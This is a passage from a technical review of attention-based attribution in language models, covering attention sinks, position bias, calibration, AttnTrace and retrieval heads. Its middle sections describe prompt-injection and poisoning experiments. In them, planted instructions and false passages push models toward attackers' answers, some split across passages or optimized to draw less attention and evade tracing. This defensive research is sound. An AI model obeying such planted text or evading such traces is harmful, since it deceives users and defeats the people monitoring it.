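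Averaging over heads brings dispersion back even in these models. *DashAttention* (2026) points out that keeping only the top $k$ tokens limits a head's entropy to $\log k$, but that some designs average softmax weights over several heads before they choose the blocks. A weighted average of softmax distributions disperses as each of them does, so the choice of blocks becomes noisy in long texts. The same proof applies when attention averaged over heads is used as an attribution.

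## Attention that goes to uninformative tokens and favoured positions

Even when a head's attention isn't dispersed, much of it may be unrelated to the question. In most language models, a large share of attention goes to the first token, whatever it is. Documents at the beginning and end of a prompt also tend to get more attention than those in the middle. Any average over heads includes both effects.

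### The first token

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the first effect while trying to run chat models on endless conversations. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes more and more memory, so they kept only the most recent ones. For several models, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that the model is choosing among) rose sharply as soon as the first few tokens of the text dropped out. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens of a book in memory, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

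The content of the first four tokens hardly mattered, because replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. In Llama-2-7B, heads in all but the bottom two layers gave the first token a very large weight. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. If a token has 80% of a head's weight, removing it makes every other weight five times as large, which never happens in training. The damage varies between models. Removing the first tokens raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.12 to 17.90.

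In GPT2-Medium, the first token receives 52% of the total attention, according to *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024). In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the attention in the largest model goes to this token, but that figure is the share of heads. The shares of heads imply only that the token gets at least 63% of the attention in the largest model and at least 37% in the 8B model.

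Attention sinks can form even when the text is meaningless. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found a sink at the first token in 99% of the heads of Llama-3-8B, using a threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens. With random tokens, the figure was still 91%. It fell to zero when a single token was repeated 64 times, because every position then has the same hidden vector and the attention is shared among them.

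### Why sinks form

Softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Xiao and colleagues proposed that the head then puts the surplus on the first token, which is the only one that every later position can attend to. Kaul and colleagues tested the second half of this explanation by letting the first ten tokens attend to one another in both directions. The fifth token then became the sink. They tested the first half by adding 1 to the softmax denominator:

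$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{m \le i} e^{z_{im}}}$$

Letting the weights sum to less than 1 allows a head to attend to almost nothing. In a comparison of two otherwise identical small GPT-2 models, this change reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4% without hurting performance. Gu and colleagues likewise found no attention sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters when they replaced softmax with a function that doesn't normalize the weights.

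These experiments show that sinks depend on normalization, but they don't explain why so many heads would have no relevant token to attend to. Barbero and colleagues argue that it is useful for a head to leave the tokens' vectors mostly unchanged, which it does by attending to a sink. Every attention layer mixes the vectors of different tokens, and with enough layers or a long enough text, the vectors become too similar to tell apart.

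To support this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model's internal vectors when they removed the special marker that opens the text and serves as the sink. They also trained small models on the same amount of text with different context lengths. Sinks hardly formed at a length of 128 tokens and became common at longer ones, as the theory predicts. This training experiment is better evidence than the comparison of the three Llama models, which differ in more than size. Removing the marker also takes away an input that the model always had in training, so the Gemma experiment can't separate the effect of losing the sink from the effect of an unusual input.

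The two accounts are compatible, since normalization explains why an idle head needs a sink and mixing explains why idle heads are useful. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, a 2026 paper, argues that softmax models need sinks for tasks that require them to act only after a trigger. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that behaves this way. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker.

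### Large weight, small contribution

In the apostrophe head, the opening marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. A sink that lets a head do nothing must have a short vector, as Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove. Suppose that the sink gets a weight of at least $1 - \epsilon$, that no value vector is longer than $V$, and that the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens together contribute a vector of length at most $\epsilon V$, so the sink's own contribution can't be longer than $\delta + \epsilon V$. Dividing by its weight gives

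$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

Suppose a sink token receives an attention weight of 0.95, the head's output is no longer than 0.1, and the other tokens' vectors are no longer than 1. The sink's vector is then at most 0.16 long, so the sink contributes little to the output despite receiving 95% of the attention. Norm-based scores correct for this by taking vector length into account as well as attention weight.

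But some sinks do contribute information. Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. The first kind had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. Setting these to zero hardly changed the model's final vectors, but replacing them with ordinary value vectors changed the final vectors a lot. The second kind had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same information to many positions. Language models may not have the same mixture, but the result is a reason to check a sink's value vector before discarding the attention weight on it.

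What a sink does to an averaged score depends on where it is. Take two passages after an opening marker, and two heads:

| | Marker | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Head B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The marker isn't a source, so its weight doesn't count, and passage 2 ranks first. Head A has little effect on this result because most of its attention goes to the marker, which is reasonable. Dropping the marker and rescaling each head's remaining weights to sum to 1 would be a mistake, because a head that attends mostly to the marker would then have as much influence as one that attends mostly to the passages. Head A would split 0.75 to 0.25 and head B 0.20 to 0.80, and the averages would be 0.475 and 0.525, almost a tie.

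If the text has no marker and the sink is the first word of passage 1, that passage's average rises to 0.79 and it ranks first whatever the question is. Gu and colleagues note from earlier studies that sinks can also occur later in the text, at words with little meaning. A passage that contains one gets a high score whether or not it is relevant to the question.

Sinks complicate removal tests as well. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model on text in which a marker always came first. Removing the marker raised the model's prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so an ablation test would make the marker appear very influential. In a model trained without a fixed marker, whichever token came first became the sink, and the loss didn't change. An experimenter who wants to measure the influence of information should therefore leave the opening marker in place.

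### Models trained to avoid sinks

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. This let a head contribute almost nothing without attending to a sink such as the first token. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. Their models had up to 15 billion parameters and performed slightly better with the gate than without it. This suggests that models need a way to suppress a head's output, but that it doesn't have to be a sink.

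With a gate, raw attention weights are easier to read in that less weight goes to an empty token, but harder in that a head can put 0.9 of its attention on a passage while its gate is close to zero. An attribution for such a model would therefore have to include the gate. Gating may also change which sinks remain. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gating eliminated the sinks with negligible value vectors but produced more of the other kind.

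Adding 1 to the denominator has had less consistent results than Kaul and colleagues' experiment suggests. Xiao and colleagues had tried it in a model with 160 million parameters, which still needed several of the first tokens in memory to perform normally. Putting a learned sink token at the start of every training text worked better, since the model then needed only that token. The sink remains, but it falls on the added token instead of on the sources.

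A fixed list of sink tokens to ignore wouldn't work for diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that sinks in these models move from one step to the next, and that hiding the strongest ones does little harm. For ordinary models, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sinks as concentrated in specialized heads, many of which are redundant. The model can still depend on the first token even if it doesn't need all of those heads.

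### More attention at the beginning and end

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, measured position bias in Vicuna-7B, a chat model with a 16,000-token context. They gave it a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and averaged the attention over layers, heads and the tokens of each document. Attention followed a U-shaped curve, highest for documents near the beginning and end. The curve kept this shape when they shuffled the documents. The prompt opened with the question, so the first token wasn't part of any document.

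They then looked at questions that the model answered wrongly when the right document was in tenth place. For each, they found the document whose wording was most similar to the model's answer. In 74% of 712 cases, this document was among the ten with the most attention, compared with 50% expected by chance. Similar wording is only a rough sign that the model used a document, but the result suggests that position bias is partly faithful. If the model relies too much on the first document, a high score for that document accurately reflects that reliance, even though the document is irrelevant.

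To separate the two influences, Hsieh and colleagues assumed that the attention on a document is the sum of its relevance and a bias that depends only on its position. They put the same dummy document in each position, measured the attention it received, and subtracted this from the attention on the real document in the same position. The table shows how often the right document, when placed in the middle of the prompt, was among the three with the highest scores.

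| | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Raw attention | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Attention minus dummy | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Raw attention was barely better than chance. Positional bias hurts most in the middle, so the gain would presumably be smaller for documents in other positions.

Subtraction may not be the right operation. If position adds a constant to the attention logits, softmax turns it into a factor that multiplies the weights, and division would be more natural. Hsieh and colleagues tested how well an additive model and a version based on logarithms predicted the differences between documents in new positions. The rank correlations were 0.76 and 0.75, respectively, so the choice made little difference in their data.

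They also redistributed the attention inside the model according to the corrected scores. This raised the accuracy of Vicuna and another 7-billion-parameter model by 6 to 15 points when the right document was in the middle. Position bias therefore affects the model's answers as well as how well attention explains them.

### Calibration with an empty question

The dummy document requires an extra run of the model for every position. In-context re-ranking, a method that Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, proposed for search engines, replaces the question instead. The prompt contains the documents first and the question $Q$ last. Each document token $i$ gets the attention from the question's tokens, summed over heads and layers. The method repeats this with "N/A" as the question and subtracts:

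$$s_i(Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in Q} a_{\ell h}(i, j), \qquad c_i = s_i(Q) - s_i(\text{N/A})$$

A token can only attend to earlier ones, so the documents' vectors are the same in both runs. The model can reuse them, so calibration adds only about 30% to the running time. Before summing the $c_i$ of each document, the method drops tokens whose score is more than two standard deviations below that document's average.

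This invented example has three documents of ten tokens each, and document 2 contains the answer. The numbers are averages over heads to keep the example readable.

| | With the question | With "N/A" | Difference | After dropping tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Document 2 | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Document 3 | 0.108 | 0.110 | −0.002 | 0.018 |

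Document 2 ranks last by raw attention but clearly first after subtraction, because its attention more than doubled when there was a real question. In document 3, nine tokens gained 0.002 each, but a full stop lost 0.020. The document's tokens have a mean score of −0.0002 and a standard deviation of 0.0066, so the cutoff, two standard deviations below the mean, is −0.0134, and the method drops the full stop. The full stop was probably a sink that received attention when there was no real question, and we can infer little about the document from its loss.

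Summing attention over tokens favours long documents. Calibration also removes part of this advantage, because long documents get more attention when the query is "N/A" too. Chen and colleagues claim their scores avoid the advantage because attention weights sum to 1, but that doesn't follow.

The tests used Llama-3.1-8B on two collections where a single document can be enough (SciFact and FiQA) and two that require combining documents. The first two columns show scores for the order of the top ten results, and the others show the percentage of relevant documents among the top five.

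| | SciFact | FiQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1 | 38.1 | 55.9 | 72.6 |
| Without calibration | 71.3 | 28.8 | 52.1 | 64.4 |
| Only the question's last token | 68.2 | 24.4 | 41.9 | 52.6 |
| Neither | 60.9 | 20.1 | 41.1 | 50.3 |

Calibration helped on all four, by 3.8 to 9.3 points. Using every token of the question, instead of only the last one, helped even more.

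With the empty question, both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B gave more attention to documents at the beginning and end, and Llama also gave more to titles, names and punctuation. Subtraction doesn't remove all of this bias. On a collection of articles about COVID-19, the full method scored 66.8 with the documents in the search engine's order and 72.8 with the order reversed. Subtraction also can't remove a preference for documents that repeat the question's words, because "N/A" contains none of those words. For a query asking for launch pads operated by NASA, the method ranked a general definition of a launch pad first.

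Calibration doesn't always help with attribution. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) left it out of their citation study, *Citation Failure*, because it lowered performance in preliminary experiments, for which they give no numbers. They used attention to find evidence for an answer the model had already written, while Chen and colleagues ranked documents for a question. This difference may affect whether calibration helps.

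Calibration may also harm some contributive attributions. It subtracts the attention that a text gets regardless of the question, but a text can also influence the output regardless of the question. For example, an injected instruction to ignore the user and print a certain sentence might attract as much attention under "N/A" as under the real question. Its calibrated score would then be close to zero even though it determined the output.

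### How attention divides when the answer is wrong

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured attention to relevant documents, irrelevant documents and the sink separately in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and placed that document in one of five positions. For each head, they added up the weights on a document and averaged the total over the tokens of the response. They called the heads that gave the relevant document the most attention contextual heads. These were rare, with only 2 of the model's 672 heads giving the relevant document more than 0.2 of their attention on average, and 37 giving it more than 0.1.

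The table averages their results for the top five heads. It includes only questions that the model answered correctly when given only the relevant document, so the other documents caused any wrong answers.

| | Relevant document | All 19 irrelevant documents | Most attended irrelevant document | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
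| Relevant document alone | 0.51 | – | – | 0.28 |

When the answer was wrong, the relevant document lost about two thirds of its attention, nearly all of it to other documents, while the sink's share hardly changed. In these heads, competition between documents accounts for the difference, and a low weight on the relevant document does indicate that the model made little use of it. Even when the answer was right, the irrelevant documents together got more attention than the relevant one, but each got far less. These averages combine all five positions, so part of the difference could come from position bias if the model made more mistakes when the relevant document was in the middle.

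Zhu and colleagues also changed the attention directly, replacing the total weight $\pi$ that a head gave the relevant document with $\pi^{\tau}$ and rescaling the rest. With $\tau = 0.1$, a weight of 0.10 becomes 0.79. Doing this in the top 20 contextual heads raised accuracy from 59% to 92%, above the 85% the model reached with the relevant document alone. Suppressing attention to the document in the same heads lowered accuracy to 32%, close to the 28% the model reached without the document. A milder increase in fewer than 20 random heads, with $\tau = 0.3$, improved accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

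This is much stronger evidence that attention affects the answer than Dangal and Shakya's experiment, which raised attention to function words in every head at once. The number of heads mattered here too. With $\tau = 0.1$ in 600 heads, accuracy fell below its starting point, even though the extra attention went to the right document.

That experiment required knowing which document was relevant. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained vectors, called focus directions, to add to the queries and keys of contextual heads so that these heads attend more to the relevant document without it being identified in advance. At the best strength, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%. The additional attention on the relevant document came mainly from the sink, not from the irrelevant documents. At a higher strength, the most attended irrelevant document also received more attention, and accuracy dropped to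 45.8%. On a broader set of tasks with 32,000 tokens, even the best of four settings improved each model's average by less than one point.

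## Correcting attention scores without choosing heads

Calibration subtracts the attention that a text would get regardless of the question, but it doesn't help when several texts compete for the same role. AttnTrace, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2025 and have since revised, addresses that problem. It still averages over all layers and heads, so it needs no training or list of useful heads. It changes which tokens count toward a text's score and which texts the model reads together.

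### Top tokens and random subsets

The method starts from an answer that the model has already written. The model reads the instruction, the context $\mathcal{C}$ and the answer in one pass. Write $A_i(\mathcal{C})$ for the attention that context token $i$ receives from the answer, averaged over layers, heads and answer tokens. For each text $t$, AttnTrace picks the $K$ tokens with the highest $A_i$, a set called $R_t$, and ignores the rest. With $|C_t|$ tokens in the text, its score is

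$$e(\mathcal{C}, t) = \frac{1}{\min(K, |C_t|)} \sum_{i \in R_t} A_i(\mathcal{C})$$

AttnTrace then draws $B$ random subsets of the context, each with a fraction $\rho$ of the texts, and has the model read each subset with the same instruction and the same answer. The final score is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b\,:\,t \in \mathcal{C}^{(b)}} e(\mathcal{C}^{(b)}, t)$$

where the sum runs over the subsets that contain text $t$. The defaults are $K = 5$, $\rho = 0.4$ and $B = 30$. With 50 texts, the model reads 20 at a time, and each text turns up in about 12 of the 30 subsets.

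The formula divides by all 30 subsets, which adds some noise because some texts appear in more subsets than others. Counts of 9 and 15 are both common, and a text that appears in 15 subsets scores two thirds higher than one that appears in 9, even if both get the same attention whenever they are present. Dividing by the number of subsets that contain the text would avoid this.

Averaging attention over only the $K$ highest-scoring tokens in each passage helps when a few words make a passage relevant. Suppose a relevant passage of 100 tokens has five tokens with an average attention of 0.004 and 95 with 0.0001, while every token of an irrelevant passage has 0.0004. The mean over all tokens is 0.0003 for the relevant passage and 0.0004 for the irrelevant one, so the irrelevant passage ranks first. With $K = 5$, the scores are 0.004 and 0.0004, and the relevant passage ranks first.

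However, the tokens that AttnTrace keeps aren't always the meaningful ones. Wang and colleagues observe that attention within a text concentrates on tokens such as full stops, and they suspect that the model uses these to collect information about the sentence. If so, the attention on a full stop is worth counting, but if the full stop is only an attention sink, counting it inflates the text's score.

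### Whether less competition explains the gain

Wang and colleagues argue that subsampling works because texts with the same effect are less likely to occur together in a subset, so attention is less divided. A small example with one head and four one-token texts shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Two influential texts have exponentiated logits of 4, and the other two have 1. With the full context, the exponentials sum to 10, so each influential text gets a weight of 0.4 and each of the others gets 0.1.

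When the head processes every possible pair of texts, an influential text gets 0.5 next to the other influential one and 0.8 in each of its two remaining pairs, an average of 0.7. A weak text gets 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, an average of 0.3. The gap grows from 0.3 to 0.4, but the ratio falls from 4 to 2.33, because the weak texts also compete with fewer texts for attention. If we divide by all six pairs, as AttnTrace's formula does, the scores are 0.35 and 0.15, and the gap shrinks from the original 0.3 to 0.2.

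The ratio falls whatever the numbers are, provided that the logits stay the same. Let two texts have exponentials $u > v$. In a subset with both, the ratio of their weights is $u/v$. Every subset with only the first text has a counterpart in which the second takes its place. If the other exponentials add up to $R$, the ratio between these two weights is

$$\frac{u/(u+R)}{v/(v+R)} = \frac{u}{v} \cdot \frac{v+R}{u+R}$$

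which is at least 1 but smaller than $u/v$. Averaged over all subsets, renormalization in a single head therefore brings the two texts closer together and never changes their order.

On HotpotQA, with ten poisoned texts in each context, Wang and colleagues divided each text's score by the mean score of all the texts. The poisoned texts had higher relative scores on average with AttnTrace than with average attention, whereas in the example the relative score of an influential text falls from 1.6 to 1.4.

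Part of the difference may come from the top-token averaging, since the comparison includes both of AttnTrace's changes. But subsampling also improves the ranking when $K$ stays at 5, so it must do more than renormalize each head. It may shift the balance between heads, since a shorter context raises attention weights more in dispersed heads. In the three-head example from the discussion of dispersion, two heads give the relevant token a logit of 6 and the third gives a full stop a logit of 12. Cutting the context from 10,000 tokens to 4,000 raises the relevant token's average weight from 0.026 to 0.061, but the full stop's only from 0.31 to 0.33.

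The other possibility is that the queries and keys themselves change. When a text is missing, later tokens no longer carry any of its content, so fewer positions hold content that supports the answer. Wang and colleagues don't separate these effects. One could separate them by taking the logits from one full run, renormalizing them over random subsets without rerunning the model, and comparing the results with actual reruns.

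Competition also remains common in the subsets. If 5 of 50 texts are poisoned, a subset that contains one of them contains 1.6 of the other four on average, and only 13% of such subsets contain none.

### Finding planted texts

Most of the test design comes from *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier ablation-based method by some of the same researchers. It searches a long context by elimination. To find the five most influential of 200 texts, it splits the context into eight groups of 25, scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits those in half. It repeats this until each remaining group is a single text.

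The score is usually a Shapley value, the average amount by which a group raises the probability of the answer when groups join the context in random order. Some texts matter only when another text is present, so TracLLM averages only the largest increases, such as the top fifth. It can also combine several scoring methods by taking each text's highest score. The number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the number of texts, but tracing each answer still takes minutes.

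Both papers plant five texts that push the model toward a wrong answer, and each method then picks five texts as the likely causes. In three collections of long documents (MuSiQue, NarrativeQA and QMSum, averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words), each planted text is an instruction, and the methods choose among 100-word passages. In NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, the planted texts are false passages among the 50 that a search system retrieves for a question. The table gives precision for Llama-3.1-8B. AT2, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, learns a coefficient for each head, and "each text alone" measures the answer's probability when that text is the only context.

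| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds, MuSiQue | Seconds, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 410.7 | 170.2 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
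| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 403.7 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 21.7 | 8.1 |

Recall for the false passages is nearly identical to precision, but it is lower for the planted instructions (0.81 for AttnTrace on MuSiQue) because an instruction can be split across two passages. About six passages then count as planted, and a method that returns five can't find them all.

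AttnTrace has a real advantage on the false passages but only a small one on the instructions, where testing each text alone scores within 0.05 of it in a fifth of the time or less. With Qwen-2-7B, AttnTrace and TracLLM score the same on the instructions, at 0.93 or 0.94 on all three collections, but AttnTrace leads by 0.09 to 0.15 on the false passages. ContextCite's running time is longer than it would be in normal use, because the experiments used 500 ablations per answer instead of the default 64 to match TracLLM's computation.

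Removing one text at a time did very badly, with a precision of 0.17 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, because the planted texts are redundant.

AT2 beats average attention on all the instruction tests and loses to it on all the false-passage tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads that matter differ between tasks, so coefficients learned on one task don't transfer well to another. That is plausible, but text length could also explain the results. AT2 sums the attention on a text's tokens, whereas the average-attention baseline in these tests takes the mean. The documents consist of 100-word passages, so the choice between sum and mean hardly matters for them, but retrieved texts vary in length. If the false passages are shorter than the genuine ones, summing lowers their scores relative to the genuine ones. With Qwen-2-7B, AT2 does about as well as average attention on HotpotQA and slightly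 worse on the other two.

Wang and colleagues also varied each part of AttnTrace. Values of $K$ between 5 and 10 worked best. With $\rho = 0.1$ and five planted instructions, $K = 5$ improved precision by 10% and recall by 7% over averaging all the tokens, and the choice of $K$ mattered less with larger subsets. Accuracy was clearly lower without subsampling, and using more subsets improved it up to a point. They ran these tests only on planted instructions, in MuSiQue and NarrativeQA, so it isn't clear which part produces AttnTrace's lead over TracLLM on the false passages.

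### Easy and hard cases for the method

RAGOrigin, designed to trace false passages in search-based systems, scores each text separately and takes about half as long as AttnTrace. It did as well as AttnTrace on the planted instructions and better on the false passages, with a precision of 0.97 to 0.99. It does worse when an answer depends on several texts together. When the attacker spread one instruction over four passages, RAGOrigin's precision fell to about 0.33, while AttnTrace reached 0.78 to 0.84.

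Wang and colleagues say that attention captures the joint influence of texts. Yet four given passages all land in the same random subset only about 2.6% of the time, so AttnTrace usually finds the parts without ever giving the model the complete instruction. More likely, each part attracts attention from the answer on its own, perhaps because the answer repeats some of its words.

They also optimized planted texts to attract less attention while still producing the attacker's answer. AttnTrace identified the right text in every successful attack. Pruthi and colleagues had hidden what a classifier used, but they could retrain the model, whereas this attacker could only change the text. The test was fairly lenient because each of the 50 questions had only ten genuine texts, and the planted text came last, where text tends to get more attention anyway.

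A trace can also narrow what another tool has to inspect. DataSentinel, a detector of malicious instructions, flagged every long document as malicious, including the clean ones. When given only AttnTrace's top three texts, it wrongly flagged 6% of clean documents but missed up to 21% of successful attacks, depending on the type of attack.

Planted texts are generally a favorable case for attribution. They state or demand the answer almost word for word, and because the answer is false, the model is unlikely to know it from training. Trinh and colleagues found that attributions become unreliable when the model already knows what a text contains, and none of these tests covers that situation.

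In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) ran AttnTrace with its original defaults on a harder task. Using two collections of conversations, they traced statements by AI agents back to the earlier messages and tool results those statements depended on. Edge F1 is the F1 score for the links between dependent turns. Source recall is the share of original sources, such as a user's message, that the method finds. The results are percentages for Llama-3.1-8B.

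| Method | Edge F1, ConFETTI | Edge F1, TauBench | Source recall, ConFETTI | Source recall, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 39.5 | 20.3 | 34.6 | 18.6 |
| AT2 | 39.6 | 17.0 | 38.1 | 21.0 |
| AttnTrace | 27.2 | 14.7 | 51.9 | 35.5 |

AttnTrace found more of the sources but drew more wrong links, and it took about 3 seconds per statement on ConFETTI, compared with 0.2 for the other methods. Tang and colleagues kept every turn whose score was at least 85% of the highest. Subsampling may pull scores closer together, as in the one-head example, so that more turns pass this threshold, which would raise recall and lower precision. A different threshold might suit AttnTrace better, but they didn't tune one for each method. Language models produced the reference links, with some human checking, so recall and precision measure agreement with those annotations rather than what the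 agent relied on.

A bigger problem for all three methods was that the agent's earlier messages often already included the original information. The agent then draws on its own summary when it writes the final statement and hardly attends to the source. Tang and colleagues applied each method again to every intermediate message, working backward. On ConFETTI, this raised edge F1 from 39.5 to 72.1 for average attention but only from 27.2 to 46.6 for AttnTrace. A fixed rule that links each tool result to the call that requested it accounts for roughly a third to half of the improvement in edge F1.

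### Evidence for single words of an answer

AttnTrace gives one set of scores for a whole answer, but someone checking a long answer may want the source of a single figure in it. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding that source. For each token of the answer, the method takes the two prompt tokens with the most attention, averaged over all heads of one layer just past the middle of the model. It then pools the evidence for all the tokens in the phrase being checked. It drops any evidence token without other evidence nearby, because isolated peaks are often sinks. AttnTrace does not try to exclude such peaks.

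When a model produces a word, its attention can't take into account the words that come later. Suppose an answer says "The city spent forty thousand euros on the bridge", and the documents list spending on many projects. When the model produces "forty", it hasn't yet written "on the bridge", so its attention at that point may not single out the right document. Ding and colleagues therefore run a dependency parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together grammatically. The parser finds the verb "spent" and the words attached to it, and the method adds the evidence from those words to the evidence from "forty". If the sentence continues with "and ninety thousand on the tunnel", the method leaves that part out.

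They tested this on two datasets in which annotators had marked the source passage or sentence for each phrase. The table shows the percentage of phrases for which the method chose the marked source.

| Evidence | QuoteSum, Qwen2 7B | QuoteSum, Llama 2 7B | VERI-GRAN, Qwen2 7B | VERI-GRAN, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase alone | 79.4 | 81.3 | 70.9 | 66.7 |
| The whole sentence | 92.5 | 93.2 | 79.9 | 76.1 |
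| Words chosen by the parser | 93.3 | 94.0 | 84.6 | 78.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from simply using the rest of the sentence. The parser adds less than a point on QuoteSum and 2 to 5 points on VERI-GRAN, where it presumably helps with sentences that contain several figures.

Marked sources only show which passage supports a phrase, so Ding and colleagues also removed the chosen passage and measured the drop in the phrase's log-probability. For Qwen2's answers on QuoteSum, the drop was 0.81 for a random passage, 4.08 for the passage chosen using evidence from the phrase alone, and 6.17 for the passage chosen using the parser. The best possible choice would have given 6.41. These results are good evidence of faithfulness, at least for answers that mostly copy phrases from the documents, as these did. The method took 54 milliseconds per phrase.

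### Explaining a closed model with an open one

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give users access to the attention weights of their main models. Wang and colleagues therefore ran Llama-3.1-8B on the contexts and answers of closed models and used its attention weights. With three planted instructions in MuSiQue, this method found 92% of the planted passages for GPT-5, 91% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 88% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with 93% for Llama's own answers. They then removed the five suspected passages and ran the closed model again. The attacker's answer appeared in 60% of GPT-5's responses before removal and in none after. The rate fell from 51% to 0% for Gemini and from 59% to 3% for Claude.

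The rerun is the important part because it measures an effect in the closed model itself. Llama's attention played no role in producing GPT-5's answer, so it can only predict what GPT-5 relied on. That prediction is easy when one text plainly calls for the answer.

Ding and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When Qwen2 wrote the answers on QuoteSum, choosing passages with Llama 2's attention gave a drop of 6.18, compared with 6.17 using Qwen2's own. Tang and colleagues found that the methods ranked the same whether or not the model that supplied the attention had written the conversation. If another model's attention works equally well, the method is probably detecting a match between answer and source that any competent model's attention would reflect, rather than anything specific to the model that wrote the answer.

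The substitution looks much weaker when the sources are less obvious. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing one sentence at a time and recording how the odds of "yes" changed. Average attention was very similar across open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90 (the share of variance that one model's values explain in another's). But an open model's attention explained a median of only 0.1% of the variance in these changes for a closed model, and 0.5% for another open model. Similar attention across models therefore doesn't make attention a good explanation of any of them.

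Those last figures probably understate how informative attention is. Removing a sentence can push the answer toward "yes" or toward "no", but an attention weight has no sign, so even a perfect measure of the size of the effect could have an $r^2$ near zero. Chlenski and colleagues also tested another unsigned measure, the distance the model's final internal vector moved when a sentence was removed. It explained a median of 11% of the variance in closed models' effects, which is low but far more than attention explained.

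The removal effects measured in an open model did much better, explaining a median of 40% of the variance in a closed model's removal effects. For short contexts, measuring removal effects in the open model is therefore a better substitute than reading its attention. For long contexts, where those measurements take minutes, the open model's attention can be used to choose a short list of candidates, and removing those from the closed model's prompt takes only a few more queries.

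## Finding the heads that retrieve information

AttnTrace and in-context re-ranking add up the attention of every head, although most heads may play no part in finding the passage that answers a question. Detectors are methods meant to identify the heads that do. They score each head on examples with marked evidence and keep the highest-scoring heads for use on other texts. Researchers then usually ablate the selected heads to see whether the model can still find information. Depending on the detector, a head may score highly for copying a token, attending to the evidence, changing the model's output when the head is perturbed, or writing something that makes the answer more likely.

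### Heads that copy

The term "retrieval head" comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used a test known as needle in a haystack, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question about it. One of their needles recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco. A head copies a token if, when the model generates that token, the head gives its largest attention weight to the same token inside the needle. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, the copy score is

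$$\text{copy}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

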